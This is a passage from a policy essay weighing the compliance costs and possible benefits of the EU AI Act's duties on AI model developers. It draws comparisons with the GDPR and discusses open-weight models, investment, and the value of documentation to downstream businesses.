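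Differences between countries' rules may cost developers more than differences between states' rules. Christoph argues that a developer could reuse one evaluation report in several countries if regulators agreed on its minimum contents, such as the version tested, the access testers had and the methods they used. Without a common structure, he warns, a developer could end up preparing five different packages. This is an opinion piece and the number five is illustrative, but a shared format looks fairly easy to adopt, since regulators wouldn't have to agree on how safe a model has to be.

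### What can data protection law teach?

The GDPR has a longer record than any AI law, and some of its measured effects are large. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel estimated in 2022 that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

The duties on AI models are unlikely to affect developers as the GDPR did. The GDPR applied to millions of organisations, including hobbyist app developers. If compliance costs €5,000 and an app earns €1,000 a year, it makes sense to withdraw the app. The AI Act's safety duties apply to a few dozen companies at most, and each has already spent tens of millions of euros training a model. The basic documentation duties also apply to smaller developers, but some of these developers have published some of the best training-data summaries, so the summary duty, at least, seems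 affordable.

The analogy with data protection law works better for the costs of uncertainty. GovAI suggests that delays may have become rarer partly because regulators clarified how that law applies to language models. If the AI Act follows the same course, its costs should be highest in the first year or two of enforcement and then fall. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the GovAI researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers. Extending GovAI's count of delays through 2027 would test whether costs rise and then fall as predicted.

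The GDPR also changed what companies do outside Europe. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) traces GDPR terminology in the privacy policies of language-model developers. Only Mistral referred explicitly to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence that the Act had imposed few costs abroad by late 2025, because privacy policies are a poor place to look for the effects of a law about training data and safety.

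### Investment and open models

Sceptical investors come up in the interviews by Hacker and colleagues, but a fall in European investment would be hard to attribute to the duties on models. European developers had less money and fewer chips than American ones long before those duties began, and investors also react to the GDPR, energy prices and recent releases by American companies.

Withholding an open-weight model affects more than the developer's own customers. When Meta kept its multimodal models out of the EU in 2024, European businesses couldn't use them in their own products, though Meta still offered a text-only version. The stated reason was privacy law, but the AI Act's safety duties, which have no open-source exemption, could have the same effect.

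If a safety rule discouraged Western developers from releasing open models, European businesses might turn to Chinese ones. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that Chinese open models are closing the capability gap, have weaker safeguards, and are harder for Western regulators to reach. If so, the rule could leave Europeans using less safe models. This is plausible, but there is no documented case of it under the AI Act.

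### What might companies gain?

Some companies expect to benefit from the rules. Participants in the study by Hacker and colleagues valued having one EU-wide law instead of many national ones, and some saw compliance as a competitive advantage. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one whose developer can show how it tested for security.

Legal certainty became a more popular argument after the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) suggests that the EU's stability now looks like an advantage, and reports that Austria wants to attract leading AI companies. GovAI says that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

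The AI Act didn't protect Europeans in June, because an American company had to obey an American order regardless of EU law. A developer could gain protection from such orders only by moving much of its business and computing out of American reach. The EU has also just rewritten parts of the Act.

Better information for the companies that build on these models could be worth more. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model and each would spend €5,000 finding out what the model can't safely do. If the documentation that the AI Act requires gives them half of that information, they save €2.5 million in total, probably far more than the documentation cost to write.

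In autumn 2025, a few months after the documentation duty began, companies still told Hacker and colleagues that it was unclear how responsibilities were divided between model developers and their customers. The researchers proposed a voluntary reference repository for general-purpose models. One inexpensive way to find out whether the duty is worth its cost would be to ask a few hundred of the developers' customers whether the documents had saved them any testing or changed which model they bought.
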